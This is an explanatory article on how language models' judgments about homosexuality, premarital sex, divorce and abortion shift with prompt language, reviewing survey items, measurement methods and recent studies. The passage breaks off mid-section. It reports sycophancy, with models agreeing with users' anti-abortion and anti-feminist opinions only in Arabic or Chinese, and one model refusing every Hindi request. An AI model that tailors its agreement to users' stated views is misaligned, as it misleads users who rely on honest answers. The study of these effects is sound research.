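# Why language models answer questions about sexuality and marriage differently in different languages

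## How the same question is put to a model in two languages

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. One model usually serves users in dozens of languages, so people in Amman and Chicago may be using the same one. Researchers have found that a model's moral judgments can shift with the prompt language, the language in which the user writes the question. Homosexuality, premarital sex, divorce and abortion are obvious topics to test for such shifts, because opinion on them varies so much from country to country. Researchers disagree about what causes the shifts and whether a well-made model should show any.

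Suppose a researcher asks a model in English how far homosexuality can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and it answers 9. She then asks the same model the same question in Arabic, in a new conversation, and it answers 6. (These figures are invented.) The lower score might reflect opinion in Arabic-speaking countries. It might come from an Arabic phrase that sounds harsher than the English one, or from training that made the model more guarded about this subject in one language than in the other. The difference might also be chance, in which case a second attempt in Arabic could return an 8.

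### The survey item

The question comes from the World Values Survey (WVS), which Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan and his team started in 1981. The WVS surveys representative samples of adults about every five years. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it included 93,728 people in 64 countries. Most interviews took place face to face.

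The IHSN, an international network that catalogues household surveys, keeps the English wording from an earlier wave of the survey. The interviewer shows a card and asks whether each of several actions can "always be justified, never be justified, or something in between", then reads out the word "Homosexuality". The respondent picks a number from 1, "never justifiable", to 10, "always justifiable". Separate codes record "don't know" and "no answer". The interviewer asks about divorce and abortion in the same way. Questions of this form are the survey's justifiability items.

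People's answers to the homosexuality item differ widely between countries. In the World Values Survey (2023) file for Jordan, with interviews from 2018, 89.5% of respondents chose 1, and the mean calculated from the file's counts is about 1.3. In the World Values Survey (2024) file for the United States, from 2017, 17.1% chose 1. Our World in Data's chart *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) combines answers 1 to 4, while many comparisons with language models use the mean or the full distribution of answers.

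The local majority, the view that most people in a named population report in a representative survey, is clear enough in Jordan, but survey data are incomplete in some of the places where a comparison with models would be most useful. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared models with survey data on ten items, including those on homosexuality and abortion. They had to drop Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because each had no valid answers for at least one item. Three of those five countries are Arabic-speaking. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, had the same problem and describe the gaps as concentrated on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies.

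Researchers can take questions that have already been translated from the World Values Survey (WVS). The WVS supplies its master questionnaire in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish, and each national team must translate it into every language that 15% or more of the population speaks. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the latest wave has more than 50 translations. Egypt's Arabic questionnaire is in the World Values Survey (2023) files for that country. Many researchers still make their own versions. For *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), an English–Arabic comparison, researchers chose 30 WVS questions, prepared four wordings of each, ran them through machine translation and had native Arabic speakers correct the result.

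### How a model arrives at an answer

In pretraining, the first of two broad stages in building a model, developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing in many languages, most of it English. This produces one set of numerical weights for all those languages. The model's answer to an Arabic question about homosexuality draws partly on patterns from Arabic writing and partly on patterns from the rest of the collection, and nobody can determine the proportions from outside the model.

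A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on example conversations and on judgments of which of two replies is better. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches the model what to decline and how to handle sensitive subjects. Some developers publish a model at several stages, which lets outsiders ask the same question before and after each step. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) did this with four versions of the OLMo 3 family of open models: the pretrained version and the versions after training on example replies, after training on preferences between replies, and after a last round of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. For most large commercial models, outsiders can question only the finished version.

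Safety training leads models to refuse to answer some questions, which distorts the evidence in two ways. Some researchers avoid items that are likely to be refused. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* considered the items on homosexuality and abortion but used another question, partly for this reason. Other researchers ask anyway and lose data. Of the ten items Tao and colleagues used, one model, GPT-3.5-turbo, sometimes refused to answer those on homosexuality and abortion, but no others. Refusals may also differ within a language. In *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, one model refused questions in Iraqi dialect but none in standard written Arabic, so "Arabic" may be too coarse a label here.

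Chance also affects the answer. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A model that gives "6" a probability of 40% and "7" a probability of 30% will return different numbers on different occasions, so a single answer is a poor guide to the average. Always taking the most likely piece, called greedy decoding, makes the answer nearly repeatable, but that answer can differ a good deal from the ones the model usually gives under sampling.

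In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) measured how much the prompting and decoding method affects results for four small open models on 143 World Values Survey prompts. He rescaled each answer to run from 0 to 1 and took the average squared distance between the model and a country's human mean. That distance is 0.009 between the United States and Britain, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. With the same questions in the same language, Mistral's distance from the American public was 0.022 when he let it reason first and sampled its answers, and 0.188 when he kept the reasoning but used greedy decoding. Stable estimates required about 100 samples, but most of the earlier studies he lists used between 1 and 10. His models are much smaller than current commercial ones, so the exact figures may not apply to those, but the need to repeat the question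 does. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reports that several newer systems, most notably the DeepSeek models, give inconsistent answers from call to call.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what the repeated answers represent. Libovický treats each conversation as comparable to one survey respondent. Daryani and colleagues object that variation across a model's replies need not correspond to variation among people. They instead ask for the whole distribution in one reply (the percentage at 1, the percentage at 2, and so on), repeat the request ten times and average the results. The dispute matters less for comparing two prompt languages, because that requires only an average in each language and an estimate of its uncertainty.

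### Three answer formats

Researchers most often ask the model for a bare number. Tao and colleagues told it to return a score without giving reasons, turned randomness off, and used ten versions of the opening line to reduce the effect of any one wording. That line told the model it was "an average human being". In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), the prompt instead describes a particular respondent and has the model simulate that person. Neither request is quite the same as asking for the model's own verdict, so if a study uses different requests in different languages, its results are not directly comparable. Scales vary too. The LessWrong post *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* asked for ratings from 0 to 100 of how "important and positive" each topic is for society, 20 times per topic and language. Someone who thinks homosexuality is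 entirely justifiable could still be unsure how to rate its importance.

Agree-or-disagree answers are simpler to collect than numerical ratings but lose more information. If ratings of 6 and above count as "agree", for example, a drop from 9 to 6 doesn't show up, but a drop from 6 to 5 changes the answer.

Open-ended requests for advice come closest to ordinary use. A user writes that his brother has come out as gay and asks how to treat him, and the model replies in several paragraphs. A person or another model must then grade the reply, and that grader may be harsher or less competent in one of the languages. The format is still worth using because users rarely ask for a number. A writer in The Argument, an online magazine, complained that none of the papers she had read gave a good sense of what a model would actually tell people in Cairo, New Delhi or Beijing. Libovický concedes that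 a model may endorse a value in answer to a survey question and produce text at odds with it elsewhere. The numerical format therefore measures a difference most precisely but is the least useful for showing whether users encounter it.

### The cross-language difference

For a question q and a prompt language L, the cross-language difference is

D(L, q) = (mean answer to q in language L) − (mean answer to q in English).

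On a justifiability item a negative D means that the model rates the act as less justifiable in L than in English.

In this invented example, a researcher asks the homosexuality item ten times in each language. The English answers are 9, 9, 8, 10, 9, 9, 8, 9, 10 and 9, which average 9.0. In Arabic the model refuses twice and otherwise answers 6, 7, 5, 6, 7, 5, 6 and 6, which average 6.0. So D(Arabic, homosexuality) = 6.0 − 9.0 = −3.0. The standard error, which is how far chance alone would typically move that figure, is about 0.34, so chance is a poor explanation for this gap. If the researcher had asked only once in each language, the difference could have been anywhere from −1 to −5, or a refusal could have left her with no number at all.

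D depends on how the two refusals are counted. Leaving them out gives −3.0. Counting each as a 1, on the theory that a refusal means disapproval, gives an Arabic mean of 5.0 and a D of −4.0. The choice can't be settled by arithmetic, but it is sensible to leave refusals out of D and report each language's refusal rate beside it. Dividing a difference by the length of its scale makes it comparable with results from a 0-to-100 scale, so −3 out of a possible 9 becomes −0.33. Even then, the two questions may not mean the same thing.

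D is also only a difference, so a D of −3 may come from something that lowers the Arabic number or something that raises the English one. English is the reference point because most studies use it that way, but the English answer isn't inherently neutral or correct. When Tao and colleagues prompted GPT models in English, they found that the answers resembled the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

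### What each explanation predicts

The proposed explanations lead to different expectations about D, and a study can in principle tell them apart.

| Explanation | What D should look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Local majorities: answers follow prevailing opinion where people speak the language | Same sign as the gap between national surveys, and similar size | Compare D with survey gaps, item by item |
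| Translation: the two wordings differ in meaning | D changes when an equally good rewording replaces the first | Use several independent translations |
| Prompt language as a clue to who is asking | D shrinks when both prompts name the same country | Add "I am from Jordan" in both languages |
| Uneven safety training | D appears mainly in refusals and hedging, and grows between the pretrained and the finished model | Ask at each training stage |
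| Weaker command of the language | Answers are noisier on all subjects | Add questions with no moral content |

In the first row, the size of the difference matters as much as its direction. If Jordanian opinion fully determined the Arabic answers, their mean would be near 1.3. The invented Arabic mean of 6.0 is shifted less than halfway toward that figure, which would support at most a partial influence. A difference that comes only from unequal wording is a translation artefact. Asking each question in four wordings, as the English–Arabic study of 2024 did, is a reasonable start on detecting one.

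The row on safety training is somewhat crude. Training might teach a model to speak warmly of gay people in English but have only part of that effect in Arabic. D would then grow even if the model never refused to answer, so an increase in D from one training stage to the next is a better sign of safety training's effect than refusals alone.

Weaker command of a language is the explanation most easily mistaken for the others, because random errors in scores near the end of a scale pull the mean towards the middle. Suppose the model would answer 9 in any language it handled well, but half of its Arabic replies are effectively random numbers from 1 to 10. Random replies average 5.5, so the Arabic mean falls to 7.25 and D is −1.75, even though the model has no tendency to judge more severely in Arabic. Including items that score near 1 in English helps separate the two explanations. Noise would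 push those scores up, whereas a general tendency to judge more severely in Arabic would leave them near 1. Zahraei and colleagues included 47 benign questions, such as how important family is, and 29 sensitive ones, but they leave open whether the poorer match with survey data in Arabic, Persian and Turkish reflects culture or language skill.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. If D were −3, for example, one point might come from a harsh translation, one from noise, and only one from what Arabic texts say about homosexuality. Local majority opinion could also supply the content of an answer while the prompt language acts as the clue that triggers it. A study that tests only one explanation can therefore find support for it without ruling out the others. A negative D on homosexuality in Arabic matches Jordanian opinion, but noise would also produce a negative D in any model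 that starts from a 9.

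## What has been measured on sexuality and marriage

Few researchers have asked models about sexuality or marriage in more than one language and published the answers topic by topic. The two most direct tests are small and informal, and their results seem to conflict. In one, models rated homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion lower in Arabic. In the other, a parent whose son had come out as gay got almost the same advice in six languages. The larger academic studies cover moral judgment in general, and at most a few of their questions are about sexuality.

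### Ratings in four languages

The forum post from March 2026 reports how four models rated topics from 0 to 100 when prompted in four languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion were generally lower in Arabic, while Islam, Christianity and religion in general scored higher. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores. The post states no findings about divorce.

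Ratings of gender equality, democracy and free speech were comparatively stable across languages, so they can serve as a control for noise. If weaker command of Arabic explained the lower scores for homosexuality, it should also have lowered the scores for gender equality, which the models almost certainly rate highly in English. The lower scores for homosexuality therefore probably have a cause more specific to the subject, though it could be as simple as the Arabic word in the prompt.

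For each topic, the author calculated the standard deviation of a model's average scores in the different languages, which shows how widely those averages are spread. Averaged over all topics, it was 6.9 points for Opus 4.6, 6.0 for GPT-5.4 and 4.2 for each of the smaller models. If a model had the same score on a topic in three languages and a lower one in the fourth, a standard deviation of 6.9 would mean a gap of about 14 to 16 points, depending on which version of the formula the author used. That is a little over one point on the survey's scale from 1 to 10. Because the average includes the stable topics, the gap on homosexuality may well be larger.

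The larger models look more sensitive to language than the smaller ones, but the evidence for this is weak. The author compared the four models with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether several groups of numbers differ by more than chance would explain, and got p = 0.12. If all four models were equally sensitive, differences at least this large would appear about one time in eight. Sonnet 4.6's sensitivity is also hard to judge, because it scored nearly every topic between 60 and 70, which left little room for differences between languages, and it refused every request in Hindi.

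That p-value comes from a test of differences between models, so it doesn't count against the finding on Arabic. The author reports no significance test for differences between languages, but 20 answers per language should be enough to detect a gap of 15 points. If a model's answers in each language have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two 20-answer averages has a standard error of about 3 points.

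The meaning of a lower score is less clear, because the prompt asked about each topic's value to society. A model could rate abortion lower in Arabic without judging it more wrong. The author treats the results as a general trend rather than as proof that a model holds a separate set of values in each language.

### Advice in six languages

In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2025) asked questions closer to the ones users ask. She based 15 questions on the World Values Survey, some taken directly from it and others phrased as requests for advice. Human translators translated them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. She then asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in English and in each of the other five languages, for a total of 810 attempts.

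In one question, a parent says that their son is gay, adds "I don't believe in that" and asks what to tell him. Piper found almost no differences between languages, despite expecting strong ones. In every language, ChatGPT advised the parent not to judge, suggested reading more and reconsidering, and recommended LGBT-friendly resources. It mentioned "care, understanding, and love" in English and told the parent to listen "with an open mind and an open heart" in Arabic.

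Piper also asked about violence in marriage, using a message from a woman who writes that her husband hit her for the first time while she was "kind of yelling at him" and asks whether it was her fault. All three models told her in every language that it was not, and they consistently recommended hotlines or support organisations. The models also strongly disagreed in all six languages that a son's education matters more than a daughter's and that men make better leaders.

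On another item, models typically agreed strongly that people who dress, act or identify as the opposite sex should be treated the same as anyone else. Only 12% of people in the World Values Survey strongly agree, according to Piper.

Piper's open-ended questions produced more variation. When asked which qualities children should learn at home, ChatGPT listed good manners, independence and hard work in Chinese, and tolerance, independence and perseverance in English. DeepSeek's Chinese answers consistently put tolerance and respect first, which counts against a cultural explanation. Piper concluded that people should be slow to attribute such differences to culture when many are random.

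Three repetitions were enough for her to detect a model changing its advice outright between languages. When a user with a worried sister wanted to join a protest against new labour laws, DeepSeek was reassuring in English but reliably tried to talk the user out of it in Chinese. ChatGPT didn't do this. No such change between languages appeared in the case about the gay son.

### Why ratings can move when advice does not

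The two tests agree on gender equality, which was stable in both. They conflict only over homosexuality, and even there both can be right.

A model's approval rating can fall substantially before its advice changes. If a model rated homosexuality at 80 in English and 65 in Arabic, it might still tell a parent in both languages to listen and avoid judgment. The parent also asked what to say to a son, which is a different question from whether homosexuality is good for society. Many people who disapprove of homosexuality would also advise listening. ChatGPT also urged the parent to reconsider, which revealed something of its attitude, but a moderate drop in approval could easily leave that advice unchanged too.

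Sample size matters more for Piper's result. Suppose ChatGPT gave noticeably more conservative advice in one Arabic conversation out of five. Three conversations would miss this about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If none of three replies is conservative, the true rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. Pooling the three models' nine Arabic replies lowers that limit to about 28%, but only if the models behave alike, which the protest question gives reason to doubt. Piper therefore has good evidence against a complete reversal in Arabic but much weaker evidence against an occasional one.

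The two tests have no model in common, and Piper's came five months earlier. GPT-5.4 might give different advice from ChatGPT-4o, or ChatGPT-4o might have shown the same drop in ratings if someone had asked it for them. Piper also compared the advice by reading the replies, without a scoring scheme, which works for detecting an obvious change of position but less well for a slightly cooler tone.

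The ratings alone aren't enough to tell whether Arabic-speaking users ever receive worse advice, and a model's judgment could still vary by language even if its advice doesn't. To test how ratings and advice are related, a researcher would have to ask one model for both, at least 20 times per language, and have graders score the advice without knowing its original language. Until then, the safest interpretation is that prompt language moderately changes ratings of homosexuality, usually without a corresponding change in the advice.

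### Agreement with users about abortion

A third piece of direct evidence, on abortion, shows that the prompt language does affect what users read. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. The researchers presented opinions to GPT, Gemini and Claude models in several languages and counted the cases in which a model agreed in only one language.

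Arabic accounted for well over half of these cases in GPT and Claude, and the Arabic cases were mainly anti-feminist and anti-abortion opinions. In Gemini, Chinese had the largest share at 47%, compared with 17% for Arabic. The Chinese cases were mostly anti-feminist, anti-abortion and pro-atheist opinions. English produced no more than two cases in any model. Only five opinions drew agreement in a single language from all three models. These concerned atheism and abortion, and the language was Arabic for three of them.

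Piper's parent also stated an opinion, and ChatGPT did not agree with it in any language. The contrast may be due to the subject, since a model may treat abortion, but not a son's welfare, as a question on which reasonable people differ. It may also be due to sample size, because a test with many opinions will find rare failures that one question repeated three times will miss.

Agreement of this kind is different from a lower rating, because a model that agrees more readily with everyone in Arabic would agree with more anti-abortion users without being more opposed to abortion itself. The concentration on anti-feminist and anti-abortion opinions counts against that explanation only if the test also included plenty of opposite opinions. The Chinese cases fit poorly with the idea that some languages are simply more conservative than others. Agreement with both anti-abortion and pro-atheist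 opinions is an unusual combination, and homosexuality received relatively high scores in Chinese in the ratings test.

### Moral-foundations questionnaires

Before these tests, researchers mostly used questionnaires from moral psychology. According to Moral Foundations Theory, people's moral judgments rest on a few basic concerns, including care for others, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and purity. Sexual morality falls largely under purity, which covers ideas of sanctity and contamination.

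*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) measured moral bias in models that don't write answers. Its main multilingual model, XLM-R, turns a sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers inserted good and bad actions into questions such as "Should I [verb]?" and found the direction in which the lists varied most. Good actions lay towards one end and bad actions towards the other, so the researchers could give any sentence a moral score, normally between −1 and 1, based on its position along that direction.

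On simple phrases, the scores correlated well with human judgments, at 0.86 in English and Chinese and 0.77 in Arabic, where 1 would be a perfect match. They were less reliable on longer sentences. XLM-R gave the German for "Pure poison" a score of 0.65, probably because the German word for poison, "Gift", looks like the English word "gift". "You kissed him" scored 1.01 in Czech and −0.36 in English. Hämmerl and colleagues list this contrast as spurious, though it could easily be mistaken for evidence of a Czech tolerance of kissing.

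They then scored the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, German and English. Two of its statements concern acts that are "disgusting" or "unnatural", words that people often apply to sexual conduct, but the paper gives no separate result on sexuality. The models' scores differed by language, but the differences didn't match those between people in the countries concerned. The human data were also imperfect, since many respondents were highly educated and politically left-leaning.

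The same study also tested an existing version of XLM-R, whose developers had trained it to give translated sentences similar representations. It produced nearly identical moral scores in all five languages, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. Training on matched translations can therefore remove differences between languages, whether or not those differences reflected culture. This may help explain why newer models are so consistent.

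Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave a revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, to four models that write answers. Respondents rate how well each of its 36 statements describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). Aksoy ran it 100 times per model in each of eight languages, including Arabic and Chinese but not Hindi or Swahili. The instructions discouraged refusals by forbidding words such as "cannot" and "unable".

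Three of the six statements under Purity concern sexuality. They ask about chastity as a virtue, admiration for people who stay virgins until marriage, and unease about an acquaintance's harmless sexual fetish. The other three are about treating the body as a temple, foul language and natural medicines. No statement concerns homosexuality, divorce or abortion. Aksoy published averages for Purity as a whole, and a higher score means a stronger concern with it:

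| Model | English | Arabic | Chinese | Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.18 | 2.83 | 2.77 | 3.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.35 | 3.75 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2.67 | 2.85 | 1.81 | 2.70 |
| MistralNeMo | 2.61 | 1.82 | 2.57 | 3.07 |

Arabic raised the Purity score in two models and lowered it in the other two, so these results don't show a general Arabic effect. Chinese scores were lower than English ones in all four models, although the difference for MistralNeMo is small enough to be chance. The lower Chinese scores are compatible with the high Chinese ratings of homosexuality in 2026. Farsi scores were higher than English ones in every model, but by only 0.03 in Llama 3.1.

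GPT-4o-mini's Purity score rose by 0.40 in Arabic, roughly 16 times the standard error. Random answers don't explain the increase, because they would have pulled the score towards the midpoint of 3, and it moved away from it. But half of the Purity statements have nothing to do with sex, and the change could come from those.

Aksoy also grouped the languages into Western (English, French, Spanish and Russian) and non-Western (Arabic, Chinese, Farsi and Japanese), and reported higher Purity scores in the Western group for all four models. This appears to be a mistake for GPT-4o-mini, because its scores for the separate languages average 3.21 in the Western group and 3.47 in the non-Western group, and the published comparison swaps these two figures. The other three models do show higher Purity in the Western group, contrary to the stereotype of a permissive West. Russian accounts for much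 of this difference, as it has the highest Purity score of any language in GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3.1.

Aksoy compared the models with human answers in six of the languages. No model matched the human answers perfectly, and the gaps were larger in Arabic and Japanese than in English. All four models are now old, so the results are mainly useful as a warning that the direction of a language effect can change from model to model.

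### Moral dilemmas and everyday requests

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had models judge situations instead of answering questionnaires. The version revised in 2026 tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. It used translations of two sets of English dilemmas and one Chinese set, along with UniMoral, a collection that includes human judgments from speakers of each of the six languages. None of the four collections is specifically about sexuality or marriage, and the main results are averaged by collection and moral theory, so they don't show how the models judged any dilemmas about spouses or sex.

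The F1 score here measures how well a model's verdicts match people's, with 1 for perfect agreement. On UniMoral, the average was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Because the human judgments came from speakers of each language, a bad translation of the dilemmas can't explain the gap.

The scores don't show that the models are stricter in Hindi or Arabic, because an error in either direction counts the same. The Hindi score is low enough that some of the models may hardly have been judging the dilemmas at all. A model that always picked the first of two options would score about 0.33 if both were correct equally often. UniMoral also has only 194 dilemmas per language, and part of the gap may come from the dilemmas being harder in some languages than in others.

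Farid and colleagues next looked at the reasons one model, Qwen-3.5-27B, gave for its verdicts. A second model classified the reasons by ethical theory, and an expert checked 40 of them. The reasons most often appealed to consequences in every language except Hindi, where they most often appealed to duties and rules. The researchers see this as broadly consistent with earlier work on South Asian moral norms. Given the low Hindi scores, it could also mean the model falls back on simple rules when it understands a dilemma poorly.

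The study comes closest to sexual morality in its analysis of how the dilemmas were worded. The researchers counted words associated with each moral foundation and checked which ones predicted the verdict. In English, Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Hindi, the models were less likely to call an act permissible when the dilemma contained words linked to sanctity, the researchers' term for purity. Since this also happened in English, the effect doesn't seem to be limited to the languages of more religious societies. However, the word lists were translated from English, and translation degraded the Arabic list the most.

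They also tested whether the moral values of the people who judged each UniMoral dilemma predicted the models' choices. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, no moral foundation was a statistically significant predictor, but with so few dilemmas the test could have missed a modest connection. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) makes a more direct comparison between one model's moral judgments in several languages and World Values Survey data.

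Farid and colleagues traced phrases in the answers of another model, OLMo-2-32B, to its training data, which its developers have published. The large majority of matching documents were in the language of the answer, although most of the ten most frequent sources for both Arabic and Hindi answers were English pages. Only about 3% of an English answer matched training text word for word, and the share was similarly low in the other languages, so the models are evidently not copying out local opinions. The method can't show which documents caused a verdict, and a view can influence a model without leaving a matching phrase.

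*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) scores models from 1 to 5 on how appropriate their answers are to Arab culture, using 1,623 Arabic prompts that the researchers also translated into English and Chinese. Gemini 3.1 had the highest score in Arabic, 3.92, but scored 3.26 in English and 3.07 in Chinese. Every other model also did worse outside Arabic except Qwen3-30B, which did slightly better in English. The researchers attribute this to its weak Arabic.

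Gemini's score drops by about a sixth of the scale from Arabic to English, which shows that a recent model adapts its answers noticeably to the prompt language. But the score combines all subjects, so an English answer could lose marks for missing a point of etiquette as well as for approving of premarital sex. The researchers translated the English and Chinese answers back into Arabic before scoring them, though their own checks suggest that this affected the scores little.

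### Hindi, Swahili and newer models

There is a little direct evidence on Hindi. Piper tested it and found no change in the advice on the gay son or the violent husband. In Hindi, ChatGPT told the wife that physical violence is never acceptable and that she was not to blame. The ratings test also included Hindi, but the only finding on sexuality that its author highlights in that language is Sonnet's refusals.

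The closest larger study is *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). It tested 21 models on 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans, in English and in professional translations into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Another model judged whether each reply leaned towards traditional or secular values, and towards security or self-expression. In English, all 21 models leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive values. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards more traditional and security-minded replies.

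That is the best sign so far that Hindi can move a model in a conservative direction in ordinary use, but it is indirect because the requests weren't about sexuality. The researchers wrote some requests that contrasted progressive and traditional gender roles, but left them out of this comparison. The judge model's labels matched the researchers' labels in 80% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the type of value, so a small shift in Hindi could partly reflect its labeling errors.

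No one appears to have published a comparison of a model's answers in Swahili and English on homosexuality, premarital sex, divorce or abortion. *Cross lingual bias in large language models* (2026) compares GPT-5.2 and Gemini in the two languages, but it measures stereotypes and tone. The rate of stereotyped answers changed by up to 12 percentage points on some subjects, and the share of Gemini's answers that were neutral was twice as large in Swahili. Another study, which Piper cites, tested models on philosophical dilemmas in Swahili. Each study's results make it plausible that verdicts on sexuality would also shift, but neither indicates in which direction.

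No model released after March 2026 seems to have been tested directly on these topics. The most recent ratings come from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the only detailed comparison of advice about a gay child comes from the older ChatGPT-4o. The Arabic effect differed in direction among the four models in Aksoy's study, even though they came from the same period, so results from one generation are a poor basis for predicting the next.

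## Whether the differences follow local majorities

The simplest explanation for a lower score in Arabic is that most people in Arabic-speaking countries disapprove of homosexuality and the model's Arabic answers follow their opinion. Testing this requires opinion surveys of each language's speakers and a measure of how far the model's answers in that language have moved towards the survey results.

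### What people in these countries tell pollsters

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people in many countries whether society should accept homosexuality. *The Global Divide on Homosexuality* gives results from 2013, and *The Global Divide on Homosexuality Persists* (2020) gives results from 2019. *How People Around the World View Same-Sex Marriage* (2023) covers a different question, whether people favoured or opposed letting gay and lesbian couples marry legally. A dash means Pew gave no figure for that place in that report.

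| Population | Society should accept homosexuality, 2013 | Society should accept homosexuality, 2019 | Favour legal same-sex marriage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 72% | 63% |
| Mainland China | 21% | – | – |
| Taiwan | – | – | 45% |
| India | – | 37% | 53% |
| Jordan | 3% | – | – |
| Egypt | 3% | – | – |
| Lebanon | 18% | 13% | – |
| Tunisia | 2% | 9% | – |
| Kenya | 8% | 14% | 9% |
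| Nigeria | 1% | 7% | 2% |

Opinion in Jordan, Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria is so one-sided that the wording of the question hardly matters, but it does matter in India. Only 37% of Indians said that society should accept homosexuality, but four years later 53% favoured same-sex marriage, so a Hindi answer could match the majority view on one question and contradict it on the other. In Taiwan, slightly more people supported same-sex marriage than opposed it, but supporters made up less than half, so there was no majority for a model to follow.

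Arabic-speaking countries also differ among themselves. The Arab Barometer, a regional survey, asked in 2018 and 2019 whether being gay was acceptable. The share who said yes was 26% in Algeria, 21% in Morocco, 7% in Jordan and 6% in Lebanon, a minority in each case.

Some of the most useful survey figures don't exist. Daryani and colleagues assembled data from four survey waves but had to drop the homosexuality item for Egypt, Iraq and Morocco because, in at least one wave, half or more of the respondents had no recorded answer. Tanzania, where Swahili is a national language, is missing from the latest wave of the World Values Survey (WVS). Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries, covers Tanzania but asks whether people would like or dislike having a homosexual neighbour. Someone can disapprove of homosexuality without minding a homosexual neighbour, so the answers aren't interchangeable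 with those to the WVS item.

In Pew's *Global Views on Morality* (2014), roughly three in ten Americans called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, compared with more than half of people in China and about nine in ten in Egypt and Jordan. Divorce is lawful for Muslims throughout the Arabic-speaking countries, and opinion there is probably less lopsided than on homosexuality. If a model's Arabic answers follow local majorities, its score should therefore drop less for divorce than for homosexuality. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two drops.

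### Moving towards a majority without matching it

A model's answer can move in the direction of local opinion and still be a long way from it. A convenient measure is the share of the gap that the change of language closes:

share of gap closed = (m_L − m_En) / (h_L − m_En)

Here m_L is the model's mean answer in language L, m_En is its mean answer in English, and h_L is the mean answer in the human population being compared. The numerator is the cross-language difference D. The denominator is the value D would need for the model to match that population exactly.

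In an invented example, a model's mean on the homosexuality item is 8 in English and 6 in Arabic, and the local mean is 2. The share of the gap closed is (6 − 8) / (2 − 8) = 1/3, which leaves the Arabic mean four points from local opinion. Interpreting this result requires both the direction of the shift, which supports the local-majority explanation, and the remaining distance, which counts against it.

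A share of 0 means the language made no difference, 1 means the answer matched local opinion exactly, and a negative share means the answer moved away from local opinion. A share above 1 means the answer overshot local opinion, so a model with a share of 1.5 is as far from local opinion as a model with a share of 0.5.

The ratio becomes unstable when the English answer is already close to local opinion. An error of 0.3 points in the Arabic mean changes the ratio by only 0.05 if the gap is 6 points, but by 0.75 if the gap is 0.4 points. When the gap is small, it is better to report the remaining distance in points instead of the ratio.

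A positive share also doesn't prove that local opinion caused the shift. In the earlier example of random Arabic replies, noise alone lowered the mean from 9 to 7.25, which closes 23% of the gap to Jordan's mean of about 1.3 (1.75 of 7.7 points). A partial check is to include acts that the model condemns more strongly than the local public does. Either noise or following local opinion would raise those scores, but a general tendency to judge more severely in Arabic would not. The items near 1 described earlier are a better test for noise, provided that the local public also condemns those acts.

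Comparing means can hide another kind of mismatch. If half the people in a country answered 1 and half answered 10, the mean would be 5.5, and a model that always answered 5 or 6 would match it closely even though nobody gave either answer. This matters in any divided country, but it matters little in Jordan, where nearly nine in ten respondents chose 1.

The formula can't be applied to the March 2026 ratings, because no national survey has asked how important and positive homosexuality is for society. The lower scores in Arabic are in the direction of Jordanian or Egyptian opinion, but they can't show how much of the gap the models closed.

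### Answers that stay in the Western range

Vicario and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They put 13 questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in the languages that interviewers had used for the World Values Survey (WVS) and the European Values Study. The questions were about how justifiable things such as homosexuality, abortion, divorce and casual sex are. They used only questions found in both surveys, which excluded premarital sex.

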